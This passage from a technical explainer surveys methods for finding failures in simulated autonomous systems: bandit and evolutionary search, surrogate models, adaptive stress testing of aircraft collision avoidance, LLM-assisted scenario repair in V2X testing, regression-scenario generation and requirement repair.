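The second term is larger for buckets that the sampler has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has produced 30 failures in 60 runs and another has produced none in 5. Their scores are 0.89 and 1.36, so the sampler tries the second bucket next. If that bucket keeps producing passes, its score will fall below the first bucket's.

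Viswanadha and colleagues tried the samplers on seven driving scenarios in CARLA, for 30 minutes each. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer failures than the cross-entropy sampler, but its scenarios were more varied. Running five simulations at once let them test 2.7 to 5 times as many scenarios in the same time.

The bandit sampler can also search for violations of several requirements at once. In one test, five other vehicles approached an intersection, and the car had to stay at least 5 metres from each. When only a violation of all five requirements counted as a failure, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. The bandit sampler used runs that violated some of the requirements to guide its search. With the requirements ranked by priority and five simulations running in parallel, it eventually found a run that violated all five.

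### Evolutionary search, fuzzing and LLM proposals

Evolutionary search works with a population of scenarios instead of a single one:

```
run a population of random scenarios
repeat until the budget runs out:
    keep the scenarios with the lowest margins
    combine pairs of them and make small random changes
    run the new scenarios and add them to the population
```

Combining scenarios helps when each contains part of what makes a test difficult. In the braking test, a car at 15 m/s with 40 metres to stop and a car at 9 m/s with 25 metres to stop both have a margin of 13.8 metres. Neither is close to failing, but combining the speed of the first with the distance of the second gives a car at 15 m/s with 25 metres to stop, the scenario that failed in run 4.

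CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, fits a probability distribution to the best scenarios and draws the next ones from it. The distribution can capture relationships between parameters, such as a faster car failing at longer distances. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 falsification competition, in which one tool, ForeSee, uses CMA-ES on one part of a requirement at a time. This avoids the scale problem because ForeSee doesn't have to compare a margin in engine revolutions with a margin in speed.

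*Fuzzing* usually means making random changes to existing tests. Some fuzzers keep a changed test if it lowers the margin, and others keep it if it makes the system do something new. Dreossi and colleagues also use the term for random variations on a scenario with no feedback. A tool called a fuzzer may therefore do either closed-loop or one-shot testing.

An LLM can also propose the changes. GLLMPro, which entered the same competition, gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the margins of earlier runs. The model suggests up to eight new tests at a time, and a program discards any that are invalid or repeat earlier runs.

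One requirement was that a simulated car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds. GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in all ten trials. The LLM was given the input names "throttle" and "brake", so it probably simply applied heavy throttle. Its general knowledge was less useful for a requirement that the car stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average to find a violation of that requirement, more than random testing did.

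### Predicting the result before running the simulation

When simulations are slow, it is worth spending some computing time on choosing each one carefully. *Bayesian optimisation* uses the completed runs to build a surrogate model, typically a Gaussian process, which predicts the margin of any new scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. One common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest value of:

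predicted margin − 2 × uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 3 metres for one braking scenario, with an uncertainty of 1, and 6 metres for another, with an uncertainty of 4. Subtracting twice the uncertainty from each margin gives 1 and −2, so the program runs the second scenario, which has the lower value. Its predicted margin is higher, but the prediction is so uncertain that the scenario may well end in failure. After the run, the program updates the model and chooses again.

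ARIsTEO, another tool in the competition, is designed for models that take hours to simulate:

```
run the real simulation and fit a surrogate to the result
repeat until the budget runs out:
    search the surrogate for a failing scenario
    run that scenario in the real simulation
    if it fails there too, report it and stop
    otherwise, use the result to improve the surrogate
```

Each false prediction costs a real simulation, but it also corrects the surrogate where it was wrong.

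Another option is to train a surrogate once and reuse it. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, tried this with PX4-Avoidance, which steers drones around obstacles. Each test places two box-shaped obstacles along the drone's route and has ten parameters, five for each obstacle. The researchers ran 2,716 random tests on a reference mission with a single straight flight path, and used them to train and check a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle.

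To use the network on a different mission, the program picks the stretch of the route with the most room for obstacles around it. It rotates and shifts this stretch to line up with the reference path, so that the network can make predictions about it. The program then chooses tests in three phases:

1. It generates random obstacle layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance, repeating this 100 times.
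2. It generates more layouts, discards any with a predicted clearance above 1.5 metres, and swaps in the ones that make the set more varied. It also repeats this 100 times.
3. It runs the remaining tests in the full simulator.

Shrinah and colleagues called a test critical if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. They ran 900 simulations on three new missions, and 375 (about 42%) were critical, compared with 265 of the 2,716 random tests (about 10%) on the reference mission.

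The 900 simulations don't include the 2,716 used to prepare the surrogate. If random testing had the same 10% success rate on the new missions, 3,616 random runs would have found about 350 critical tests, close to the 375 found with the surrogate. The surrogate therefore only slightly reduced the total number of simulations needed in this study, though it would save more with each further mission.

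Its predictions were also less accurate on the new missions:

| Mission | Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Typical prediction error | Critical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (validation data) | 1 | 0.50 m | – |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

This is probably because on CS2 and CS5 the drone could also meet the obstacles on other parts of its route, which the network didn't account for. On CS5, the typical error was almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. Even so, 42% of the tests were critical, because the network only had to rank layouts well enough to pick promising ones. Retraining the network on the new results, as ARIsTEO does, could have improved the predictions, but Shrinah and colleagues didn't retrain it.

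By the criteria of a 2026 drone-testing competition, the chosen tests had the most varied obstacle layouts of any entry on all three missions, but their flight paths ranked only third or fourth for variety. Shrinah and colleagues suggest this is because the obstacles were small and confined to one part of the route. Different layouts may all make the drone swerve in the same way, so a tester who wants varied behaviour should measure variety in the traces too.

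### Finding the boundary between passing and failing

A single failure doesn't show how far the danger extends. In the braking test, we can't tell from the crash at 15 m/s and 25 metres whether the car would also crash at 27 metres, or at 14 m/s. To answer such questions, a program can search for the boundary where the margin is zero.

One way is to divide the space of scenarios into regions and examine only those that might contain the boundary. For the braking test, a first division at 12 m/s and 40 metres gives four regions:

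| | 8 to 12 m/s | 12 to 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 m | All pass | All pass |
| 20 to 40 m | All pass | Some pass and some fail |

Only the bottom right region needs further division. The program splits it at 14 m/s and 30 metres. All scenarios above 30 metres pass, because even at 16 m/s the car stops within 29.3 metres. After two rounds, the program has narrowed the search to an eighth of the original space. A few more rounds would trace the boundary, which curves through 23.3 metres at 14 m/s and 26.3 metres at 15 m/s.

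With a real simulator, the program has no formula from which to prove that every scenario in a region passes. Part-X, an algorithm that Khandait and colleagues describe, runs some scenarios in each region and fits a separate Gaussian process to the results. If the model can't classify the region with enough confidence, Part-X divides it again. Part-X can also estimate how much of the space fails, which helps testers decide when to stop.

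### Adaptive stress testing

The methods described so far can find failures that would almost never happen. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a simulated driver can nearly always cause a crash by swerving into the car under test at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A disturbance can be anything the simulator normally sets at random, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement.

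If p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s at step t, the objective is:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure

Suppose one crash requires three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, for a combined probability of 0.001. Another requires two disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each and a third with a probability of 0.0001, for a combined probability of 0.000025. The method ranks the first crash higher, even though each of its disturbances is less likely than the two common ones in the second.

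Lee and colleagues treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem. A program called the solver chooses the disturbances and learns from these rewards:

| Moment in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability density |
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | Minus the miss distance |

The miss distance measures how close a run came to failure, which guides the solver until it finds one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one earns the highest total reward. The bonus has to be large enough that an unlikely failure still earns more than a likely pass. All failures get the same bonus, however severe, whereas a search for the lowest margin favours the worst violations.

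### The solvers

Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible runs. Each branch is a choice of disturbance at one step, and the program spends more time on branches that have led to high rewards:

```
repeat for a fixed number of runs:
    reset the simulator and start at the root of the tree
    while the current point is already in the tree:
        if it has few branches for its number of visits:
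            add a branch with a new random seed
        follow the branch with the highest score
    add the new point to the tree
    finish the run with random seeds
    use the total reward to update the branches followed
    save the run if its total reward is the highest so far
```

The score has the same form as in the bandit sampler:

score = average reward after this branch + c × √(ln(visits to this point) ÷ visits to this branch)

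The constant c sets how strongly the program favours branches it has rarely tried. The program also limits the number of branches at a point to about k × visits^α. With the settings Lee and colleagues used (k = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a point with 100 visits can have about 25 branches. Without a limit, the program would keep trying new disturbances and never learn which ones work.

The program chooses random seeds instead of specifying each gust or movement. The simulator turns each seed into a disturbance, and the same sequence of seeds reproduces the same run. This works even when the program can't read the simulator's internal state, as long as the seeds control all of the simulator's randomness.

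Another option is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) compared it with tree search on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, using 32 combinations of starting positions and speeds. Tree search found a collision for 21 of the combinations, and a network trained separately for each combination found one for 30.

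They also trained a single network on the whole range of starting conditions. It found collisions from only 25 of the same 32 starting points, but those collisions were more likely on average. When the search also included other starting points close to each of the 32, it found a collision every time, though the extra attempts make this result hard to compare with the others. Training one network is much more practical than training hundreds. Dividing each of the five starting conditions into just three ranges would require 243 separate networks.

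### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their altitude. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

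The simulated pilots followed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Before responding, they flew according to a statistical model based on radar data, and the solver chose among the manoeuvres that the model allowed. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In a separate set of 100 encounters with three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25.

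In several near collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one, they crossed after ACAS X had given the first pilot an instruction but before that pilot responded, so the first aircraft started its climb from below the other. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the reversal could not prevent the near collision because of the pilots' delay.

In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same instruction. It coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

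The share of encounters with a near collision isn't a good estimate of the risk in real flights, because Lee and colleagues started from encounters that were already likely to go wrong. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Which failure is most likely depends on the model of how pilots fly. In some of the near collisions, pilots first manoeuvred against their instructions, which real pilots rarely do. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) lists as limitations the need for accurate models of everyone in the scenario and the risk that the solver settles on the most likely failure nearby rather than the most likely overall.

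### Comparing two systems

*Differential* adaptive stress testing looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. This is useful for checking whether a new version of a system has introduced a weakness. The solver runs both systems in parallel with the same seeds, and its total reward is:

(bonus if the tested system fails, otherwise minus its miss distance) − (bonus if the baseline fails, otherwise minus its miss distance) + the log-likelihoods of both runs

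The reward is therefore highest when the tested system fails and the baseline stays far from failure.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs, from 10 encounters, in which only ACAS X had a near collision. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 runs, from 22 encounters, in which only TCAS had one. It is probably better to compare encounters than runs, since runs from the same encounter can be nearly identical. The result agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

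The individual cases are more useful to developers than the totals. ACAS X tends to give its instructions later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts. In some of the 28 runs, an aircraft was climbing or descending so fast that the later instruction left too little time. A developer could make ACAS X respond earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts.

The two simulations are not perfectly matched, because once the systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different positions and the same seed can produce different disturbances. To find out whether the instruction alone caused the near collision, a developer would have to replay the encounter with the pilots' other manoeuvres held fixed.

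### When the search keeps finding the same failure

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the original adaptive stress testing method tends to repeat similar failures and find ones the car could not have avoided. They used it to generate 25 failures in a scenario where two cars approach a crosswalk with two pedestrians. In every failure, the first car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it. This happened because the reward does not favour new kinds of failure or failures that are the car's fault.

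Their first change was to add a reward for variety. When the solver finds a failure, it now gets a bonus proportional to the average distance between the new paths and those in earlier failures. To compare two paths, the program divides each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. With the same number of search iterations, the results were:

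| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian gets too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the new reward, the search found two kinds of failure that it had missed with the original. But the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, because a pedestrian can walk up to a stopped car from many directions and each path counts as different.

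Corso and colleagues' second change was to account for blame by counting a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for more than a set share of the run. RSS defines a safe distance and how a driver must respond when the distance is too short. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions in which the car had followed the rules. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most cases for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

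RSS evaluates the car's response only once the situation has become dangerous, so it could classify a car as blameless if it drove too fast past a parked van and then braked as hard as it could. The choice of rules also determines which weaknesses the search can find. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately, so their results don't show whether combining them would produce failures that are both varied and the car's fault.

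### Choosing a method

None of the eight tools in the 2026 competition was clearly better than all the others, and Khandait and colleagues advise engineers to choose according to their needs. Some tools also needed tuning for each requirement, which takes time that the number of simulations doesn't reflect.

Choosing a search method can start with how long each simulation takes. If it takes a second, an evolutionary search can run thousands of scenarios, even if most of them reveal nothing useful. If it takes an hour, it is worth spending a minute to choose the next scenario, which favours Bayesian optimisation or a surrogate model updated during the search. Training a surrogate in advance makes sense mainly when testers expect to reuse it, as the drone study shows.

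The number of possible scenarios grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values for each parameter, the braking test has 100 combinations, while the drone test with two obstacles has ten billion. Gaussian processes usually become less useful beyond a few dozen parameters, since there are too few runs to learn from. The crosswalk test has up to 300 parameters, with six disturbance values at each of up to 50 steps. Methods that build a run step by step can handle this many parameters better, because they can reuse a promising beginning and change only what follows. Tree search can also guide ordinary falsification in this way, as in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018).

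Searches that follow the margin work best when a small change to the scenario has a small effect on the result. According to *Stochastic Local Search*, falsification is often ineffective when the margin jumps suddenly or has many separate low points. In the braking test, a parked van could cause such a jump by hiding the pedestrian from the camera until the last moment. A search that samples more widely is less likely to miss failures beyond the jump. Part-X can also handle jumps because it fits a separate model to each region.

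Flaky simulations can also mislead the search. If results from repeated runs of the same braking scenario differ by half a metre, an improvement of 0.2 metres may be chance, and the search could use many runs pursuing it. Besides repeating runs, testers can use a surrogate model that accounts for random variation.

The right method also depends on what the tester wants to find. A falsification tool that stops at the first failure is enough to show that a requirement doesn't always hold. To find many kinds of failure, the tester needs to reward variety and define what makes two failures different. Finding the boundary between passing and failing takes more runs, including some that pass, but it gives developers a specific limit to improve. Adaptive stress testing fits best when almost any system would fail under sufficiently extreme conditions, provided the tester has a believable model of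 how likely those conditions are.

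## Rewriting the scenario from a diagnosis

Search methods change the values in a scenario, such as speeds, distances and gust strengths, but some tests need a different kind of change. If the canyon drone's positioning signal fails just after the drone has chosen its route, a more severe failure at the same moment cannot affect that choice. If a left-turn test has no oncoming vehicle, no combination of speeds will create a conflict. The requirement itself can also be wrong. If the clearance rule fails a car for waiting at a red light while a cyclist squeezes past, a search will only produce cyclists who squeeze past even closer.

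In each case, a person or an LLM has to use the trace to work out what was wrong with the test, and then rewrite it.

### Four kinds of follow-up

The right rewrite depends on what the last run showed. Here are four options for the car that turns right across the path of a bike:

| Follow-up | Example | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an ineffective test | The camera failed after the car had begun to brake, so make it fail earlier | Whether the car copes with a camera failure |
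| Counterfactual scenario | The car hit the bike, so run the test again with a working camera | Whether the camera failure made the difference |
| Family of regression scenarios | Keep the camera failure and the bike's timing, but vary the weather and the road | How widely the failure occurs, and later whether a software change has fixed it |
| Revised requirement or range | Apply the clearance rule only while the car is moving | Nothing new about the car, but it changes which runs count as failures |

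An ineffective test is easy to confuse with a real pass. If the camera failed just as the bike appeared and the car still stopped in time, the car handled the failure, and that result is worth keeping. The test needs repair only if the trace shows that the camera failure could not have affected the car's decision. A loop that keeps rewriting harmless tests until the system fails will lose the evidence of what the system can handle.

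### Avoiding a failure and reproducing it

Counterfactual and regression scenarios both start from a failure, but they need different information about its cause. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car that crashes into obstacle 6 on a crowded track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. But removing obstacle 3 from the full track does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it.

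For a regression family, the engineer would therefore keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary the others. For a counterfactual, the engineer would start from the full track and move or remove obstacles 1 and 3. Delta debugging, which strips a failing test down to what it needs to fail, finds only the obstacles to keep for a regression family. Each new member of the family still needs its own run, because an additional obstacle might make the car slow down and miss the three that caused a crash on an otherwise empty track.

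To find a set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash, Yaacov and colleagues' method tries 50 random removals, ranks each obstacle by how few others had to be removed with it to change the outcome, and then removes the obstacles in that order. It needed between 52 and 2,305 simulations, depending on the track and the number of obstacles, and always fewer than an exhaustive search. At five minutes per simulation, that would take between four hours and eight days, so the method suits fast simulators best.

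The effort can produce more informative counterfactuals. Yaacov and colleagues moved only the obstacles in such a set and compared the results with those of random changes and DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs. When each method had 400 simulations, theirs produced the passing scenario closest to the original in almost every setting. A closer scenario makes it easier to see why the car passed.

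A counterfactual can also turn a safe run into a failure. *CounterScene* (2026) takes a recorded traffic scene in which one vehicle yielded, removes that vehicle's safety margin, and leaves the surrounding traffic largely unchanged. In one example, a vehicle that had kept its distance accelerates into the back of the car under test. This shows that the other driver's caution had kept the scene safe, but it does not reveal a weakness in the car under test, which may have had no way to avoid the collision.

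### Testing cars that rely on radio messages

*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests vehicle-to-everything (V2X) applications and automatically repairs ineffective tests. These applications use radio messages from traffic lights and other vehicles to warn the driver or slow the car. For example, a traffic light may broadcast its current colour and the number of seconds until it changes.

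Missing messages are often less dangerous than wrong ones, because the car can detect that its information is getting old and slow down. When messages keep arriving with fresh timestamps but the reported colour is stuck on green, there is no obvious sign of a fault. A vehicle without a radio is a separate problem, because it never sends a message to show that it is there.

The engineer starts with a written description, such as "the car approaches a junction in the rain and the signal messages freeze." GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, turns it into a structured scenario that specifies the application under test, the weather, the type of junction, the vehicles, the communication settings and the faults. A program then finds a suitable junction on the map. The LLM can assign vehicles only to existing lanes at that junction, and it never writes simulator code.

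Before running the scenario, LAST-V2X checks whether the fault could matter. If the test drops several messages in a row, the car's information reaches an age of at least:

age = number of dropped messages × time between messages + transmission delay

The traffic light broadcasts every 0.1 seconds, the normal delay is about 0.01 seconds, and the application accepts information up to 1 second old. Dropping five messages makes the information 0.51 seconds old, which is within the limit. The program sends the scenario back to the LLM with the smallest number of dropped messages that would exceed the limit, which is ten.

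This check removes pointless tests, but a fault that passes it may still be harmless, because the car can detect old information. The check also helps the search described below. For an application that warns of crossing traffic, 150 simulations produced an average of 29 confirmed failures with the check and about 15 without it. The check made little difference for the red-light application, because few of the variations were impossible.

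### Why the matched run matters

In LAST-V2X, the matched run uses a twin of the car that acts on the true state of the simulated world instead of the messages. The twin has no physical presence, so it cannot get in the way of other traffic. A failure counts as confirmed only if the car that acts on the messages breaks the safety rule and its twin does not. If both fail, the traffic situation was dangerous even with perfect information.

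Wu and colleagues ran 112 scenes in CARLA, 100 of them normal traffic with no injected faults. In 60 of the 112, the car made at least one decision while its information was wrong. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this happened would have flagged all 60 scenes, but the matched runs confirmed only one failure.

This is good evidence that wrong information is usually harmless, but weaker evidence that the matched run is useful, because most testers would not treat every wrong belief as a failure. A fairer comparison would be with a monitor that reported only collisions and red-light violations. Such a monitor would probably have raised far fewer than 60 alarms, since the normal scenes had no collisions. Testers would still need the matched run to tell which of those events the messages had caused.

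### How a harmless test became a confirmed failure

In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a car approached a traffic light whose messages froze. In the original version, the freeze began after the car had decided to stop, so nothing went wrong.

The application decides at the last point where the car can still stop comfortably. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 3.5 m/s², a car at 14 m/s needs 42 metres, so it decides three seconds before the stop line. The table shows how the timing could work out, with invented times but the study's own decision rule and a three-second amber light:

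| Time | Traffic light | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 s | Green, 4 s left | Messages are correct | Messages freeze at "green, 4 s left" |
| 0 s | Turns amber | Messages are correct | Messages still show green |
| 1 s | Amber, 2 s left | Car predicts red on arrival and decides to stop | Car predicts green on arrival and drives on |
| 2 s | Amber, 1 s left | Messages freeze, but the car is already stopping | Car drives on |
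| 3 s | Turns red | Car is still slowing down | Car drives on |
| 4 s | Red | Car is about to stop before the line | Car crosses the line on red |

Making the original freeze longer would not help, because the car has already decided. The freeze also has to begin while the light is green. If it begins later, the messages get stuck on amber or red, and the car usually stops safely.

In the study, GPT-4o used a summary of the trace to identify that the fault came too late, and rewrote the description so that the messages stayed frozen through the decision. The new text went through the same steps as the original, including the feasibility check and the matched run. This time the car entered the junction on red while its twin stopped, which confirmed the failure.

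The LLM made this diagnosis with help from its standing instructions, which were the same for every test and included the principle that a frozen signal matters only if it hides a change of colour and lasts through the decision. The example therefore shows that the LLM could apply this principle to a trace, but not that it would have worked out the principle for itself.

### What search and text revision each achieved

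Wu and colleagues tried both ways of improving tests on 50 scenarios with communication faults. Only 7 produced a confirmed failure at first. For each of the other 43, a parameter search tried up to 120 variations, and separately the LLM revised the text up to five times:

| Way of improving the test | Confirmed failures from the 43 tests |
|---|---|
| Parameter search | 23 |
| Text revision | 8 |
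| Both succeeded on the same test | 6 |
| Only text revision succeeded | 2 |

Together they produced 25 new failures, raising the total from 7 to 32. The increase would probably be smaller for a typical set of tests, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included faults that were weak, badly timed or ineffective. Most of the remaining 18 tests either stayed safe or failed even with perfect information.

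When the search succeeded, it typically needed 8 simulations and never more than 27. For applications that respond to traffic lights, the search scores each test by measuring the time between the end of the wrong information and the car's next decision. If the messages become correct again 0.4 seconds before the decision, the score is 0.4. A lower score is better because it means the test came closer to failing.

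This score gives no guidance in a case like the late freeze. When the fault starts after the decision, there is no later decision to measure to, so the program assigns a fixed large number. A freeze that comes one second too late gets the same score as one that comes five seconds too late. The search may still find the answer by chance, since it can shift a fault by 2.5 seconds or replace it with a signal that sticks just before the light changes. Late faults therefore may not be among the two cases that only text revision could repair.

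The large search used a simplified backend instead of the full CARLA simulator. Wu and colleagues confirmed the main kinds of failure in CARLA but acknowledge that they haven't yet shown how well the search works there. Failures in a simple simulator often don't recur in a detailed one, as the SimFusion experiments showed. Wu and colleagues mention the simplified backend only for the search, so the results of 23 and 8 successes may come from different simulators.

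The search also had 120 tries per test and the LLM had at most five, so the results don't show that search is better per simulation. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better. Still, search made most of the repairs without any LLM calls, so it makes sense to try it first and revise the text only for tests where search makes no progress. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) relies more on LLMs, with one "teacher" model guiding another's revisions after each run.

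Once a failure is confirmed, LAST-V2X simplifies the test by delta debugging. This reduced every failure the search found to a single fault, which is a good starting point for regression scenarios.

### Varying a known failure without losing its cause

A regression scenario that exactly copies an old failure can be too easy to pass. If developers fix a collision by adjusting the software for one speed, the car will pass the original scenario but still crash at other speeds. A set of variations is more likely to reveal this, provided they all test the same weakness.

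Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, present a system for generating such families. They started with 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that the fuzzer DriveFuzz had found in CARLA. In case 098, the car collided with another road user whose path conflicted with its route. When an LLM received only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision", its variation ended with the car running a red light instead. When the LLM also received a description of the cause, its variation led to the same kind of collision.

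A program could reject the red-light scenario by comparing labels, but it is harder to spot a variation that also ends in a collision for a different reason, such as a car braking too late behind a stopped vehicle. Bug2Scenario therefore records the cause as a pattern with four parts: who was involved, how they interacted, what went wrong, and what every variation must preserve. For case 098, the evidence covers the moments before the collision, including the car's speed and braking, the objects nearby and the planned route. If the LLM proposes a detail that the evidence doesn't support, the system lists it as uncertain and doesn't require later scenarios to include it.

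The LLM then suggests changes to the traffic, route or weather, and fixed rules turn them into simulator settings. After checking and running the scenario, the system has four ways to use the result:

| Feedback path | What happened | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The scenario failed a check | Rejects or revises the scenario |
| R2 | The run contradicted the explanation of the original failure | Revises the explanation |
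| R3 | The run had no failure, or a different one | Changes the constraints on new scenarios |
| R4 | The run confirmed the same cause | Stores the pattern for later use |

R2 and R3 can be hard to tell apart. If a variation of case 098 ends without a collision, the explanation may be wrong, or the new scenario may have left out something important. A matched run of the original would help determine which.

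### Did the description of the cause help?

Cao and colleagues compared Bug2Scenario with a simpler method that gave the LLM only the scenario summary and the failure label. Each method produced 180 scenarios, one for each combination of 30 failures and six LLMs. Two doctoral students took part in reviewing the videos and traces:

| Result of the review | Bug2Scenario | Simpler method | Difference | p-value |
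|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause confirmed | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) | 6.7 points | 0.104 |
| Same cause confirmed or partly retained | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) | 10.6 points | 0.011 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The 6.7-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 10.6-point gain is more convincing, but it includes borderline scenarios where reviewers could not confirm the full cause. These scenarios may help explore when the failure disappears, but they are less reliable as regression tests.

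Even p = 0.011 is probably too low, because the test treats all 180 pairs as independent although six of them come from each original failure. If one failure is easy to reproduce, several LLMs are likely to succeed on it. Bug2Scenario's LLM also received more evidence than the LLM in the simpler method, so the comparison doesn't show whether the four-part pattern is better than including that evidence in the prompt.

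Success depended more on the kind of failure than on the method. Bug2Scenario reproduced the confirmed cause in 62.5% of attempts when the original run had one type of violation, 25.0% when it had two, and 5.6% when it had three.

Nine of the 30 failures had no confirmed variation after the first round. Cao and colleagues gave one LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results of the earlier attempts and asked it to try again:

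| Round | Failures attempted | New scenarios | Failures reproduced for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

Feedback stopped helping after the third round, and the last 72 scenarios produced no further successes. The three successes could also be due to extra tries, because the experiment didn't compare feedback with fresh attempts that ignored the earlier results.

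The difficult cases all involved several types of violation, and some of their records were contradictory. In case 094, the original labels included a collision, a lane violation and a stuck car, but the execution record confirmed only the collision. Feedback is unlikely to help when it isn't clear which failure the LLM should reproduce. Adding more history to the prompt doesn't show whether an attempt failed because the scenario was impossible to build or because it had lost the original cause, and Cao and colleagues suggest checking this first.

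The study did not rerun the families after a change to Autoware, so it doesn't show how well they detect an incomplete fix. Developers who rerun them after a change may need to include more than the scenarios that seem relevant. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for robot software, warns that a software change often affects more than the part that developers changed. A new camera model, for example, could alter when the planner brakes. The review also notes that recorded test data may need updating along with the software, which makes old and new results harder to compare.

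### When the requirement is wrong

Sometimes the system behaved acceptably and the requirement needs to change. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) reports a user study in which people often made mistakes when writing formal requirements.

Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables*, use traces to suggest corrections. In one of their examples, a car's engine must not exceed 4,650 rpm, but in one run it reached about 4,765. Several new requirements would fit that trace:

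| Possible revision | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit to 4,800 rpm | Sensible if the engine can safely run at that speed |
| Raise the limit to 46,500 rpm | Fits the trace but hardly restricts the engine at all |
| Suspend the rule after 2.56 s of nearly full throttle | Exempts exactly the moments when the engine broke the limit |
| Require the engine speed to be no higher than itself | Always true, so no run can ever fail |

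Their program searches for nontrivial revisions that fit all the traces and stay close to the original wording. They tried it on 12 requirements for six simulated systems. The most productive version generated 972 candidates, of which 557 fitted the traces and 267 also passed automatic checks for trivial statements and mismatched units. An expert then reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each system and found at least four useful ones every time.

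A "useful" revision was not necessarily safe to adopt. One top-ranked revision applied the engine rule only to brake settings from 0 to 10, while the original covered 0 to 325. The engine could then exceed the limit during harder braking without failing the test. The revision may accurately describe the software, but a safety engineer would want to know why that behavior is acceptable.

Babikian and colleagues assume that experts have already decided that the requirement is at fault, not the system. This decision has to come first, because a program that fits requirements to traces can make almost any fault count as acceptable behaviour. The revised requirement also needs testing on new scenarios, since the system is certain to satisfy it on the traces the program fitted it to.

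Engineers also need to recheck old results when they change a requirement. If they raise the required clearance from the bike to 2 metres, the earlier run at 1.7 metres changes from a near miss to a failure, with a margin of −0.3 metres. They can recalculate the margin from the stored trace without rerunning the simulation.

The operational design domain may also need revision. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a process for farm machinery in which engineers compare the intended operating conditions with their test scenarios. In its example, they add scenarios in the first two rounds and adjust the operating conditions in the third. After each change, they recheck the functional requirements, the machine's capabilities and the hazard analysis. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) similarly advises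 engineers to return to the specification that contains the error and revise everything that depends on it.

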